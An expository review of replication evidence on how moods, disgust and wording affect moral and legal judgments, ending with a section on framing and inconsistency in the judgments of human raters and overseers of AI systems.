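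In *A plague on both your houses*, Alfano makes the same distinction. He had earlier sided with the sceptics, but he now argues that the findings most troubling for virtue ethics, in which something irrelevant influences people's behaviour, are also the ones that replicate worst. He cites research in which eight features of situations explained between 24% and 74% of the variation in behaviour, compared with 3% to 18% for personality traits. Alfano points out that these features, such as having a job to do or a chance to deceive someone, all give people reasons to act. People who respond to them may act badly, but they are still responding to reasons, as virtue ethics assumes. He overstates his case by listing framing effects in general among the failures, since the disease problem clearly replicated in Many Labs.

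Alfano is just as critical of virtue ethicists, who he thinks should have questioned the experiments instead of making their theories impossible to test. Some had replied, for instance, that virtue is so rare that ordinary people's failures are no evidence against it. The philosopher Christian Miller's reply makes more definite claims about ordinary people. According to a review of his book *Moral Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks most people have "mixed traits", which are neither good enough to count as virtues nor bad enough to count as vices. Someone with a mixed trait may help a stranger partly because she is in a good mood.

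Miller's view could still be right if mood has only a small effect, because he also allows for guilt, self-interest and other motives. The failed replications don't show that Aristotle was right, either. In Weyant and Clark's study, finding a dime made no difference to whether people mailed a letter, which removes a reason to think that luck decides whether people help. Testing whether character decides it would require observing what the same people do when they find a second letter.

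## Does a good mood make people more merciful?

Someone cheerful enough to pick up a stranger's papers might also be slower to condemn a stranger who has done wrong. Mercy here means leniency in blame or punishment. Experimenters have studied severity more closely, usually by making people angry or disgusted before asking them to judge an offender. Economists and legal scholars have also searched court records for days when judges were unusually lenient or severe.

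### Opinions outside the cinema

In 1987, Joseph Forgas and Stephanie Moylan published a survey of nearly 1,000 cinema-goers at happy, sad or violent films. The questions covered politics, the future, crime and punishment, and life satisfaction. People who had seen a happy film gave more favourable answers in general and were more lenient towards offenders.

With a sample that large, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But the cinema-goers chose their own films, so nobody assigned their moods at random, and people who like violent thrillers may feel differently about crime than people who like comedies. Besides being in a certain mood, a viewer who has just spent two hours watching criminals hurt people has the film's plot to think about, which bears directly on questions about punishment.

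In *Affective influences on interpersonal perceptions*, Forgas (1991) reviewed his own research and called the effects of mood on social judgments "robust and reliable". Long afterward, large replications found a much smaller effect of mood on life satisfaction. The cinema survey doesn't appear to have had a similarly large replication.

### Anger looking for someone to punish

Anger should be the feeling most likely to reduce mercy, because it already involves blaming somebody. Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998), in *Sober Second Thought*, tested whether angry people also blame those who had nothing to do with their anger. Some participants watched a video clip of a bully beating up a teenager, chosen to make them angry, and others watched a neutral clip. All of them then read, in what they thought was a separate study, about people whose carelessness had injured someone, and judged how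 responsible those people were and how much punishment they deserved.

Angry participants who expected their answers to stay anonymous were more punitive than the neutral group. The effect was weaker among those who expected to justify their judgments to someone. This expectation did not make them less angry, but it seems to have made them rely less on their anger when they decided what the careless person deserved.

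A follow-up experiment makes it doubtful that this is a mood effect in the usual sense. Participants learned of a serious crime and then judged unrelated acts of harm. Some learned that the criminal had been punished, some that he had gone free, and some were not told what happened to him. All three groups were equally angry, but anger affected judgments of the unrelated acts only in the group that learned he had gone free.

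The three groups were equally angry but not equally harsh. That makes more sense if an unpunished crime leaves people wanting to see someone punished for it than if they were simply treating their anger as evidence about the new offender. That wish is still unfair to the next offender, but it comes from a belief about justice, and an irritating noise or a bad night's sleep would not produce it.

### A comedy clip and a man on a footbridge

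The best-known experiment on good moods and moral judgment is about permitting harm, which is only loosely related to mercy. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people say pushing him is wrong, although they would divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five.

One explanation is that the thought of pushing a man to his death causes an immediate bad feeling. Valdesolo and DeSteno, in *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment* (2006), reasoned that a good mood from another source might offset it. They showed 79 people five minutes of either comedy from *Saturday Night Live* or a documentary about a Spanish village. The participants then read the footbridge dilemma and the ordinary trolley dilemma, mixed in with some non-moral problems.

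| Clip | Pushing is appropriate | Pushing is inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 10 (24%) | 31 |
| Documentary | 3 (8%) | 35 |

The clip made no significant difference to people's answers to the ordinary trolley dilemma, where most people in both groups approved of diverting the trolley. Valdesolo and DeSteno had predicted this, because diverting a trolley doesn't arouse the same aversion as pushing a man.

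The footbridge result is fragile, however. It is statistically significant on the test used in the paper, but Fisher's exact test is safer when one cell has only three approvals, and it gives a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If one more person in the documentary group had approved of pushing, the result would not have been significant on either test. The paper also reports 38 people in the documentary group for the footbridge dilemma but 40 for the trolley dilemma, without explaining the difference.

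de la Viña (2015) contrasts the comedy-clip result with the finding that people who had a sweet drink judged no differently from people who had water. A sweet drink is a much weaker pleasure than a comedy sketch, so this is only mild evidence against the effect.

#### Happy people say yes

A larger study suggests that the comedy clip may have made people agreeable rather than permissive. In *To push or not to push?*, Pastötter, Gleixner and colleagues (2013) used music by Mozart or Barber to put 400 people in a happy or sad mood. After reading the footbridge dilemma, half were asked whether it was appropriate "to be active and push the man", and the rest whether it was appropriate "to be passive and not push the man".

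Happy people favoured pushing more than sad people did when the question was about pushing (d = 0.50), but less when it was about not pushing (d = 0.57). The same reversal appeared in a second experiment, with 360 people, which added a neutral mood. The wording of the question made no significant difference to people in a neutral mood.

Pastötter and colleagues conclude that a good mood makes people trust whatever thought is already in their heads, and a bad mood makes them doubt it. A question about pushing brings pushing to mind, and Valdesolo and DeSteno had asked only that kind of question. On this account, a happy juror would be more likely to agree that a defendant deserves whichever sentence the question proposed, whether prison or probation. Nobody in these experiments judged a defendant, so this extension to punishment is a guess.

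The wording of the passive question may also explain the result. To endorse pushing, participants had to answer "no" when asked whether not pushing was appropriate, which is a double negative. If sad people tend to answer "no" and happy people "yes" without working out what the answer implies, the same pattern would appear. The FLoRA Replication Atlas entry for *To push or not to push?* lists one reproduction of the study but no outcome.

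Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of incidental emotions on moral dilemma judgments*, ran six experiments with 727 people and reached a different conclusion. Someone who approves of pushing in the ordinary footbridge dilemma may care more than others about saving lives, care less about the rule against killing, or prefer doing something to doing nothing, and her answer doesn't show which. To separate these explanations, Gawronski and colleagues used several versions of each dilemma, varying whether a moral rule forbade or required the action and whether the action did more good than harm.

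Happiness made people less sensitive to moral rules, but it did not change how much weight they gave to the consequences or make them generally more inclined to act. The last result is evidence against the idea that happy people say yes to any proposal, because that would look like a preference for action. Sadness and anger had no significant effect.

The participants decided whether an act was acceptable, which is different from deciding whether to forgive someone who has already done something similar. If happy people care less about broken rules, they might also blame rule-breakers less, which would be a kind of mercy, but these judgments don't show whether they do. The null result for anger is also less troubling for Lerner and colleagues' findings, because their participants had an offender to blame.

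### Does disgust make people harsher?

Disgust seems to offer a cleaner test than anger, because a rotten smell can disgust people without suggesting that anybody has done wrong. In 2005, in the first published experiment of this kind, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants rated a character's behaviour as more immoral if their word appeared in the story. Later researchers induced disgust with a foul-smelling novelty spray, a dirty desk, and the scene from *Trainspotting* in which a drug addict searches a filthy toilet.

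These experiments strongly influenced moral psychology. Haidt and others were arguing that feelings drive most moral judgments and that people find the reasons afterwards. If an irrelevant smell could make a thief seem worse, that strongly supported their view.

For *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) collected every experiment they could find on whether disgust makes moral judgments harsher, including 19 unpublished ones. A positive effect size (d) means that disgust made judgments harsher.

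| Experiments | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| 31 published | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| 19 unpublished | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Published, corrected for publication bias | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

The correction method, trim-and-fill, seems to have overcorrected in the meta-analysis of moral framing. There is less reason to distrust it here, because the unpublished experiments gave nearly the same estimate without any statistical adjustment. Even the uncorrected effect of 0.11 is so small that an experiment would need about 1,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

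Landy and Goodwin treat 0.11 as an upper limit because it is hard to disgust people without also annoying them. Viewers of the *Trainspotting* scene may disapprove of the addict, and someone told to work at a greasy desk may resent the experimenter who put her there. Either reaction could make people judge more harshly, even if disgust itself had no effect.

They did find a larger effect in experiments that used tastes and smells. In the most striking of these, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) gave 57 people Swedish Bitters (a herbal digestive remedy), fruit punch or water, then asked them to judge the behaviour of six characters, including one who ate his dead dog and another who took bribes. People who drank the bitters judged the characters more harshly than those who drank water (d = 1.09).

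In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 people. On average, people rated the bitter drink 5.8 out of 7 for disgust, compared with 1.4 for water. But the average wrongness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, were 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the punch. Most of the gap between the bitter drink and water came from one large study. In the other ten combined, the gap was about 0.6 points.

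People who had the bitter drink were also more likely to suspect what the study was about, which should have made the effect larger if they were trying to help the researchers. If a pleasant taste made people more merciful, the punch drinkers should have been the most lenient group, but on average they were the harshest by a small margin.

Other replications had similar results. In 2008, Schnall, Benton and Harvey reported that people who washed their hands after a disgusting film judged wrongdoers less harshly than people who didn't. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014), in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, used the original materials and samples large enough to detect the original effect more than 99% of the time, but did not find it. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* reports two further samples, with 1,412 people in total, in which disgust did not make judgments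 more severe. It also found no support for a common defence of the theory, that the effect appears only in people who are especially aware of their own bodies. *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust* reports another failed replication, in which people recalled something disgusting.

Disgust may still be connected with moral judgment in a different way. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, pooled data from 72,443 people and found that those who are more easily disgusted tend to judge wrongdoing more harshly (r = 0.23). But this compares different people, who may also differ in religion, politics and upbringing, so it doesn't show that a bad smell in a courtroom would make anyone judge a defendant more harshly.

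### Football, birthdays and heat

Participants in these experiments judge invented characters and have no reason to worry about getting it wrong. Court records avoid that problem, since the defendants are real and the judges are doing their jobs. But none of the court studies below measured anyone's mood. They used football results, birthdays, outdoor temperature and meal breaks as stand-ins. Each of these could affect a decision without changing the judge's mood, or could change it much less than one would think.

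Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan compared juvenile court decisions in Louisiana from 1996 to 2012 with the results of Louisiana State University's football team. In the week after the team lost a game it was expected to win, according to betting odds, judges gave sentences about a month longer on average. The increase came mainly from judges with undergraduate degrees from that university, and it fell mainly on Black defendants.

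The result for judges who graduated from the university is the best reason to take this seriously as a mood effect, because they are the most likely to care about the team. But a college team plays about a dozen games a season and rarely loses one that it was strongly expected to win. The finding therefore rests on the few weeks that followed such losses, however many children were sentenced in them, and anything else unusual about those weeks could have affected the sentences.

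Eren and Mocan also found no evidence that good moods make judges more merciful, since unexpected wins had no effect on sentences. They attribute this to loss aversion, with the expected result as the reference point.

Daniel Chen and Markus Loecher found that American immigration judges granted asylum slightly more often on the day after the local professional football team won than on the day after it lost. Comparing wins with losses can't show whether wins made the judges more merciful or losses made them harsher.

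Defendants seem to get some mercy on their birthdays. Chen and Arnaud Philippe compared sentences in French and American courts and found that judges were more lenient on a defendant's birthday, but not on the day before or after. Because the effect was limited to that day, differences between defendants are unlikely to explain it. In American federal courts, the leniency affected only the days a sentence included beyond whole months.

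Leniency on a defendant's birthday looks more like a small gesture than the effect of a good mood, since nothing pleasant has happened to the judge. Most people feel they should be a little kinder to someone on their birthday, and judges may feel the same.

The research on heat has fared worst. In 2019, Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian published an analysis of 207,000 American immigration cases from 2000 to 2004. They reported that a 10°F (about 5.6°C) rise in the day's temperature reduced decisions in the applicant's favour by 6.55%, even though the judges sat indoors. They suggested that heat might have this effect by worsening the judges' mood.

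Holger Spamann reanalysed the data and found errors in both the data and the code. Correcting them reduced the estimate by two-thirds and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero. When he extended the sample to cover 1990 to 2019, the estimate changed sign, with slightly more grants of asylum on hotter days, and he could rule out an effect as large as the one first reported. He also found no weather effects in federal criminal sentences, which is unsurprising because ordinary weather has little effect on mood.

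### Judges before lunch

In the most famous court study, published in 2011, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, most of them on requests for parole. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. About 65% of requests succeeded at the start of a session. The rate fell towards zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break.

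Danziger and colleagues thought that making one decision after another tires judges, who then choose the easier option of refusing. In popular retellings, the judges were hungry and therefore bad-tempered. The records show the order of the cases and the times of the breaks, but not whether a judge was tired, hungry or cross.

The comparison is fair only if the cases heard late in a session are as strong as those heard early. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that the order of cases was not random. The board tried to hear all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and within each prison's group, prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. They succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with about 35% for prisoners with a lawyer.

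The order of cases can make a judge seem more merciful after lunch even if the time of day has no effect on his decisions. Suppose he hears prisoners with lawyers first and those without lawyers last. The prisoners' success rate will fall from 35% to 15% during the session. After the lunch break he starts on a new prison, again with the prisoners who have lawyers, and the rate jumps back up.

On these averages, the order explains a fall of 20 points, less than a third of the fall Danziger and colleagues reported. They replied that the pattern remained when they adjusted for legal representation. But whether a prisoner has a lawyer is only one sign of how strong his case is. If lawyers with several clients present their best cases first, for example, that would add to the decline even after the adjustment.

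The second objection is that successful requests took longer to hear, 7.4 minutes on average compared with 5.2 for those that failed. If a judge has six minutes left before lunch and can guess from the file how long the next case will take, he will start a five-minute case but leave a seven-minute one until he has eaten. The last cases before the break will therefore be short ones, which usually end in refusal, and the long ones he put off will come soon after it.

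In 2016, Andreas Glöckner simulated judges who plan their time like this and never get tired or hungry. Their rate of favorable rulings also fell before each break. He concluded that the published estimate of the effect was too large. The simulation doesn't show that the true effect is zero, and it assumes that judges can predict reasonably well how long a case will take.

The size of the decline is a reason for doubt. The psychologist Daniël Lakens pointed out that if a couple of hours without food affected judgment this strongly, people would notice it without statistics and would already organise working life around it. Lawyers would compete for the first appointment after lunch, and hospitals would not let surgeons operate late in the morning. The records could still hide a small effect of hunger or tiredness. To find it, a court would have to assign cases to times of day at random. Someone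 would also have to ask the judges how they felt to learn whether mood was responsible.

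## Are experts, careful thinkers and forewarned people less affected?

Court records can't show how far judges' training protects them, because nobody without that training decided the same cases. Framing researchers have made this kind of comparison for other experts. They have given doctors, intelligence analysts and philosophers the same problems as people without their training, and found little sign that the experts are less affected.

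### Doctors choosing a cancer treatment

McNeil and colleagues asked 238 patients with chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. They published the results in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). Some participants read how many patients die:

| Of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
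|---|---|---|
| Die during treatment | 10 | 0 |
| Dead by one year | 32 | 23 |
| Dead by five years | 66 | 78 |

Others read the same figures as numbers of survivors, which were 90, 68 and 34 for surgery. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, report that 75% chose surgery overall under the survival wording and 58% under the mortality wording. Patients, students and physicians were all less likely to choose surgery under the mortality wording. *Puzzle*, a short retelling on a statistics website, gives 84% and 50% for doctors, which would make them more susceptible than the average participant. But it doesn't name the study and mentions only the first month's deaths, so these figures deserve less trust.

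McNeil and colleagues thought the difference between 0 and 10 deaths seems larger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors. Similarly, in the problem about two eye surgeons, the complication with the small numbers dominated the choice.

When Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 50 medical students, 50 statistics students and 50 students from other fields, the effect was much larger. Overall, 81% chose surgery under the survival wording and 20% under the mortality wording. The gap was about 50 points for the medical students and 70 for the statistics students, but with only 25 people per wording in each group, chance could explain the difference between those two gaps.

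Some students said that the numbers didn't add up. They had read the 32 deaths by one year as additional to the first 10, and the 66 as additional to both, which makes 108 deaths among 100 patients. In a second experiment, with 180 students, Macchi and Zulato wrote "22 more" and "34 more" instead. With this change, 73% chose surgery under the survival wording and 71% under the mortality wording, compared with 64% and 22% when they used the original format.

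So at least some of the students misunderstood one of the two descriptions, which means they weren't responding to the same facts. But this doesn't explain away the 1982 result. With 45 people in each group, the 2-point gap has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so it is consistent with the original gap of 17.

I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) reports a survey of 1,431 doctors in Geneva and 1,121 recently hospitalised patients, in which framing affected both groups to a similar degree. Respondents judged an imaginary new drug from one version of a trial's results: a survival rate of 96% instead of 94%, a death rate of 4% instead of 6%, the relative reduction in deaths, or all of these together. The relative reduction isn't equivalent to the other versions, though, because it leaves out how common deaths were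 to begin with.

Framing effects are harder to study in real treatment decisions. Siminoff and Fetting, in *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions*, studied how 100 patients and their physicians chose further treatment for breast cancer, and found no significant link between how the outcomes were framed and which treatment was chosen. But the physicians tended to frame outcomes in similar ways, so the study had little variation in framing from which to measure an effect.

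### Philosophers and their own examples

Professional philosophers have more practice than most people at distinguishing differences in wording from differences in substance, and trolley problems are part of their field. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

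Everyone answered two problems modelled on the disease problem, one worded in lives saved and the other in deaths. On the first problem they saw, 32% of the philosophers chose the gamble under the "saved" wording and 79% under "die", compared with 43% and 83% of the other academics. With the conversion used for the disease problem, d is about 1.1 for the philosophers and 1.0 for the others. Both effects are nearly as large as the original one in 1981 and well above the usual 0.6.

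The two groups did not differ significantly, and the sample was large enough that the reported confidence interval excludes an advantage for philosophers of more than about d = 0.16.

Philosophers who knew about framing effects weren't noticeably less affected either. This held both for the 62% who said they were familiar with framing effects and loss aversion and for the 13% who claimed expertise in them. But that 13% was only about 65 people, so the margin of error on the size of their framing effect is around 20 percentage points. The study can't rule out a moderate advantage for specialists.

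Philosophers are also affected by the order in which they see examples. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups. A later study repeated this with trolley problems. On a scale where 7 is "extremely morally bad", participants rated diverting the trolley 3.2 on average if they saw that case first, and 4.2 if they had just judged pushing or dropping someone into its path.

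Ethics specialists were no more consistent than other philosophers. When the diverting case came first, 26% of the specialists gave both cases the same rating, and when it came second, 56% did. For the other philosophers, the shares were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift could be due to chance, since there were only 99 of them and the researchers made many such comparisons. An order effect is not strictly a framing effect, because the earlier case gives people something to compare the later one with. But few philosophers would accept that the order in which they hear two cases can make an act worse.

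If even specialists respond to the wording, responding to it may not be a mistake. Mandel suggests that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman give two reasons to doubt that this explains their results. Specialists in framing presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact. The same wording also had less influence on the second problem than on the first, which would be odd if people read it as a minimum both times.

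In a 2014 study by Reyna and colleagues, intelligence analysts were more likely than students and other adults to show the framing effect in the disease problem. Fuzzy-trace theory could explain this if professional experience makes people rely more on the gist of a problem, as growing up does. The wider evidence points to no difference, since Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis found that the type of participant had no significant influence on the size of framing effects.

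### Clever people and careful people

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind. If framing effects come from the fast kind, people who habitually deliberate should show smaller effects. Researchers have tested this with several questionnaires, including the Need for Cognition scale, which measures how much people enjoy thinking hard. Kühberger reports scattered significant findings but no consistent relationship. Numeracy, or skill with numbers, also makes little difference.

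He finds no conclusive evidence that the major personality traits matter and takes this as "conclusive evidence for the absence of an influence". That goes too far, because small studies can easily miss a weak relationship. For age, he cites a meta-analysis of 18 studies with more than 3,000 participants, in which older adults gambled less than younger ones under positive wording but not under negative wording. That would make the framing effect slightly larger in older people.

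The online-panel study by Chandler and colleagues compared workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, with participants from a commercial survey panel. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions with tempting wrong answers, the workers averaged 1.2 more correct answers than the panel participants and did about as well as students at leading universities. Yet the framing effect in the disease problem was 33 points among the workers and 27 among the panel participants who had passed a basic comprehension check, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The workers' scores may exaggerate how reflective they were, though, because 79% of them had seen the test before.

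Ability may matter so little because participants usually see only one of the two descriptions. Someone who reads only that 400 people will die has no inconsistency to notice, however good she is at arithmetic. To protect herself, she has to think of the other description unprompted and ask whether it would change her answer.

### Taking more time

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether prompting people to think carefully would reduce the framing effect. They told half of their participants to weigh arguments for and against their first reaction, and to consider how they would respond to "different ways of describing the case". These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. The median time on the first disease-type problem rose from 45 to 77 seconds, but the framing effect did not shrink significantly, among philosophers or anyone else. With nearly 1,400 answers to that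 problem, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a halving of the effect.

Other research suggests that careful thinking may help. Kühberger cites a 2008 study by Almashat and colleagues in which the framing effect was smaller when people had to deliberate about medical treatments, though the comparison group had only 54 people. He also cites experiments by Diederich and colleagues (2018) and Roberts and colleagues (2022) for the view that time pressure makes framing effects larger.

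These findings are compatible if people in a hurry rely on the most prominent words, while people with plenty of time look for reasons to support the answer those words first suggested. In that case, removing time pressure would help only until people had read the problem properly, and the extra half-minute in the philosophers' study would not help.

Some forms of deliberation may still work better than others. Having to justify an answer to someone gives people a reason to look for its faults, which a vague instruction to reflect does not. In the experiment on punishment, expecting to justify their decisions seemed to restrain angry people, but nobody has established that this expectation reduces framing effects.

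Teaching people statistics may help a little. *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* reports modest to significant reductions in several effects after medical students and residents in Argentina studied probability and sampling. Attribute framing was among the hardest effects to remove. The participants answered the questionnaire before and after the training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the questions.

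### Having seen the problem before

About a quarter of the Mechanical Turk workers said they had seen the disease problem before, compared with 7% of the panel participants who passed the comprehension check. Chandler and colleagues found no difference in the framing effect between people who had seen it and people who hadn't.

That is weak evidence that exposure does nothing, because only about 150 people had seen the problem. Within the confidence interval, the odds ratio that measures the framing effect could be anywhere from half to 1.75 times as large in one group as in the other. In the pandemic survey, the effect was slightly smaller among people who recognised the problem. That difference is well inside the interval, so the two studies are consistent.

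Neither study randomly chose who would see the problem in advance. People who recognise a famous psychology problem may have studied psychology or taken many surveys, and they may remember the point of the problem as well as its text. Either could explain the small difference. Someone who knows the disease problem may still be influenced as much as anyone else by an unfamiliar frame, such as a success rate on a medicine leaflet.

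### Knowing where a mood comes from

If the mood-as-information theory is correct, protecting against moods should be simpler, because naming a mood's cause should remove its influence. The weather survey and the soundproofed-room experiment seemed to confirm this for bad moods.

Neither is a strong test. Even if mentioning the weather removed the whole 1.71-point gap in the weather survey, that reduction would have a margin of error of at least 1.5 points. The students in the soundproofed room had a false explanation for their mood, which is useful for testing the theory but isn't what a forewarned person would have in practice. Someone who has just argued with a colleague might know why she is angry and still be unable to keep the anger from affecting her judgment.

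The result would also be hard to apply, because people would need a reminder at the right moment. If asking them how they feel is enough of a reminder, as in the experiment that Hauser and colleagues describe, a routine question about mood before an important judgment would be an easy precaution.

### Which protections have the best evidence?

The best-supported remedy for framing effects is to describe both options completely, which changes the description rather than the reader. Prior exposure to the problem has the next-best support. In a large sample, people who had seen the problem before showed only a slightly smaller framing effect, and they may have differed from the others in ways that explain it.

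Deliberation ranks below both, because the largest test found no benefit and the encouraging results come from smaller or less direct tests. Statistical training has even less evidence to support it. For numeracy, cognitive style and personality, the evidence is too inconsistent to count on any protection. Expertise most clearly fails to protect people. The comparison of philosophers with other academics was precise enough to rule out all but a small advantage, and the survey of doctors and patients also suggests that expertise helps little, if at all.

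Many of the other tests are too small to detect a partial remedy. If a form of deliberation halved a framing effect of 22 percentage points, an experiment would need about 2,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. They would be split into four groups, so that each wording is tested with and without deliberation. About 600 people would be enough if deliberation removed the effect completely. Of the remedies, naming the cause of a mood is the least settled, because both of the original experiments had far fewer than 600 people.

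## Do people who rate and check AI systems show these effects?

People judge AI systems during training, in product ratings and when supervising systems already in use. Companies train chatbots' language models partly by paying people, called raters, to compare answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. Raters then pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Users also score public chatbots, for example by voting on leaderboards. Overseers check systems in use and step in when something goes wrong,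 as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

Researchers have only recently begun to test whether wording affects how people rate and check AI systems. Few of their experiments compare strictly equivalent descriptions, and there is even less evidence on how raters' moods affect their judgments.

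### Rating the same request twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for framing effects in ratings that other researchers had collected. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and judged three pairs to be equivalent apart from their wording. This gave 281 comparisons between two ratings by the same person. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of comparisons, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

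In the most extreme case, one person rated one request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and another 0. But the two requests are not perfectly equivalent. One mentions raising the reactor's reactivity rapidly and the other maximising its power output, so a reader might think the second came from someone who wanted more electricity, just as a reader may infer something about a writer who chooses "half full" over "half empty".

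The larger problem is that nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so we don't know how many of these ratings would have changed anyway. Another dataset, PRISM, suggests that many would have. People in PRISM sometimes scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, and one person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In 19.9% of 683 pairs of nearly identical items, the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

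In PluriHarms, 29.2% of the ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 15 points. That is 9 percentage points higher than the PRISM figure, but the difference is a poor estimate of the effect of wording because the people, the material and the question were all different. The percentages also combine changes in both directions, so they don't show whether either wording made a prompt seem more harmful on average.

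Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey with slightly reworded prompts, and about 13% of participants gave inconsistent scores. They did not design it as a controlled experiment, so it adds little evidence.

The researchers also found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. They conclude that inconsistency makes judgments more permissive, instead of adding errors that cancel out. A simpler explanation may be that high ratings produce apparent consistency, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

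These results are good evidence that individual ratings are unstable. They are much weaker evidence that framing is the reason.

### Claims that sound authoritative or exciting

De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested whether the wording of a claim affects what people believe. They built a dataset called FrameRef from short factual claims that people can check against Wikipedia. A language model rewrote each claim in five styles, which appealed to authority, consensus, emotion, sensation or prestige. For example, "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas" became "It is widely acknowledged that Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas". A second model checked that each new version made the same claim as the original.

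For the human test, De Lima and colleagues chose 20 true and 20 false claims, each in its original wording and the five new ones. They recruited 120 people online, and each person judged 20 claims without looking anything up or seeing two versions of the same claim. The 2,400 judgments were split evenly between true and false claims. People accepted 70% of the true claims and 55% of the false ones.

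The wording had a statistically significant effect on how often people accepted false claims (p = 0.038), but not on how often they accepted true ones (p = 0.23). The effect on false claims was small. The reported test statistic implies that the acceptance rates for the six wordings typically differed from their average by about 5 percentage points, while chance alone would produce a difference of about 3.

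Even this result is fragile. The test treats the 1,200 judgments of false claims as independent, although they came from 120 people and concerned only 20 claims. A result with a p-value just below 0.05 might not be significant in an analysis that allowed for this. The experiment also doesn't show that wording matters more for false claims than for true ones, because one effect can be significant and the other not even when they are similar in size.

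De Lima and colleagues also report that framing effects appeared only when people felt familiar with the topic. Their evidence is that, on familiar topics, people accepted false claims significantly more than half the time under several wordings. But those wordings included the original, under which people accepted false claims 66% of the time, so comparing each rate with 50% can't show that reframing the claims made people more gullible.

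Some of the new versions also give readers a reason to believe the claim. A statement that really is widely acknowledged is more likely to be true, so accepting it more readily doesn't clearly violate description invariance. The participants also judged isolated claims, not a chatbot's answers. The experiment makes it plausible that an answer's tone affects raters, but it doesn't measure that effect.

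There is more direct evidence that raters are more likely to prefer an answer if it matches the user's views. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues that found this in existing preference data. However, the raters were responding to what the answer said, so this would not count as a framing effect.

### Changing the question, the order or the scale

Developers also choose how to ask raters for a judgment. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which people compared two paths and only the question differed between groups. A control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Two other groups each answered a question designed to make their choices fit one of two mathematical models of preference. One model scores a path by the rewards collected along it, and the other by how far its decisions fall short of the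 best available ones.

Systems trained on these answers, using the model that the question was meant to match, reached near-optimal behaviour more often than systems trained on the control group's answers. So a developer can get more useful data by changing the question. But the questions asked people to consider different things, so this is closer to giving clearer instructions than to redescribing the same options. The participants' choices between paths also had a measurable best answer, which many comparisons of chatbot answers lack.

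*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) suggests that asking raters which answer is better may draw their attention to good features, while asking which is worse may draw it to bad ones. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which people chose between two holiday destinations, one of which had more good features and more bad ones than the other. People tended to pick that destination both when asked which they preferred and when asked which they would cancel. Most of the reward models tested in the paper were also sensitive to framing, but the paper provides no new evidence about human raters.

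The order in which raters read two answers could also affect which one they prefer. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compares human votes with the choices of three language models acting as judges. People preferred the second answer almost exactly half the time, while all three models favoured it, one of them in more than 60% of cases. However, the researchers may have shuffled the answers after people voted, which would produce an even split in the human votes whether or not the original order had influenced them. The comparison therefore may not show that people are less affected by order than the models.

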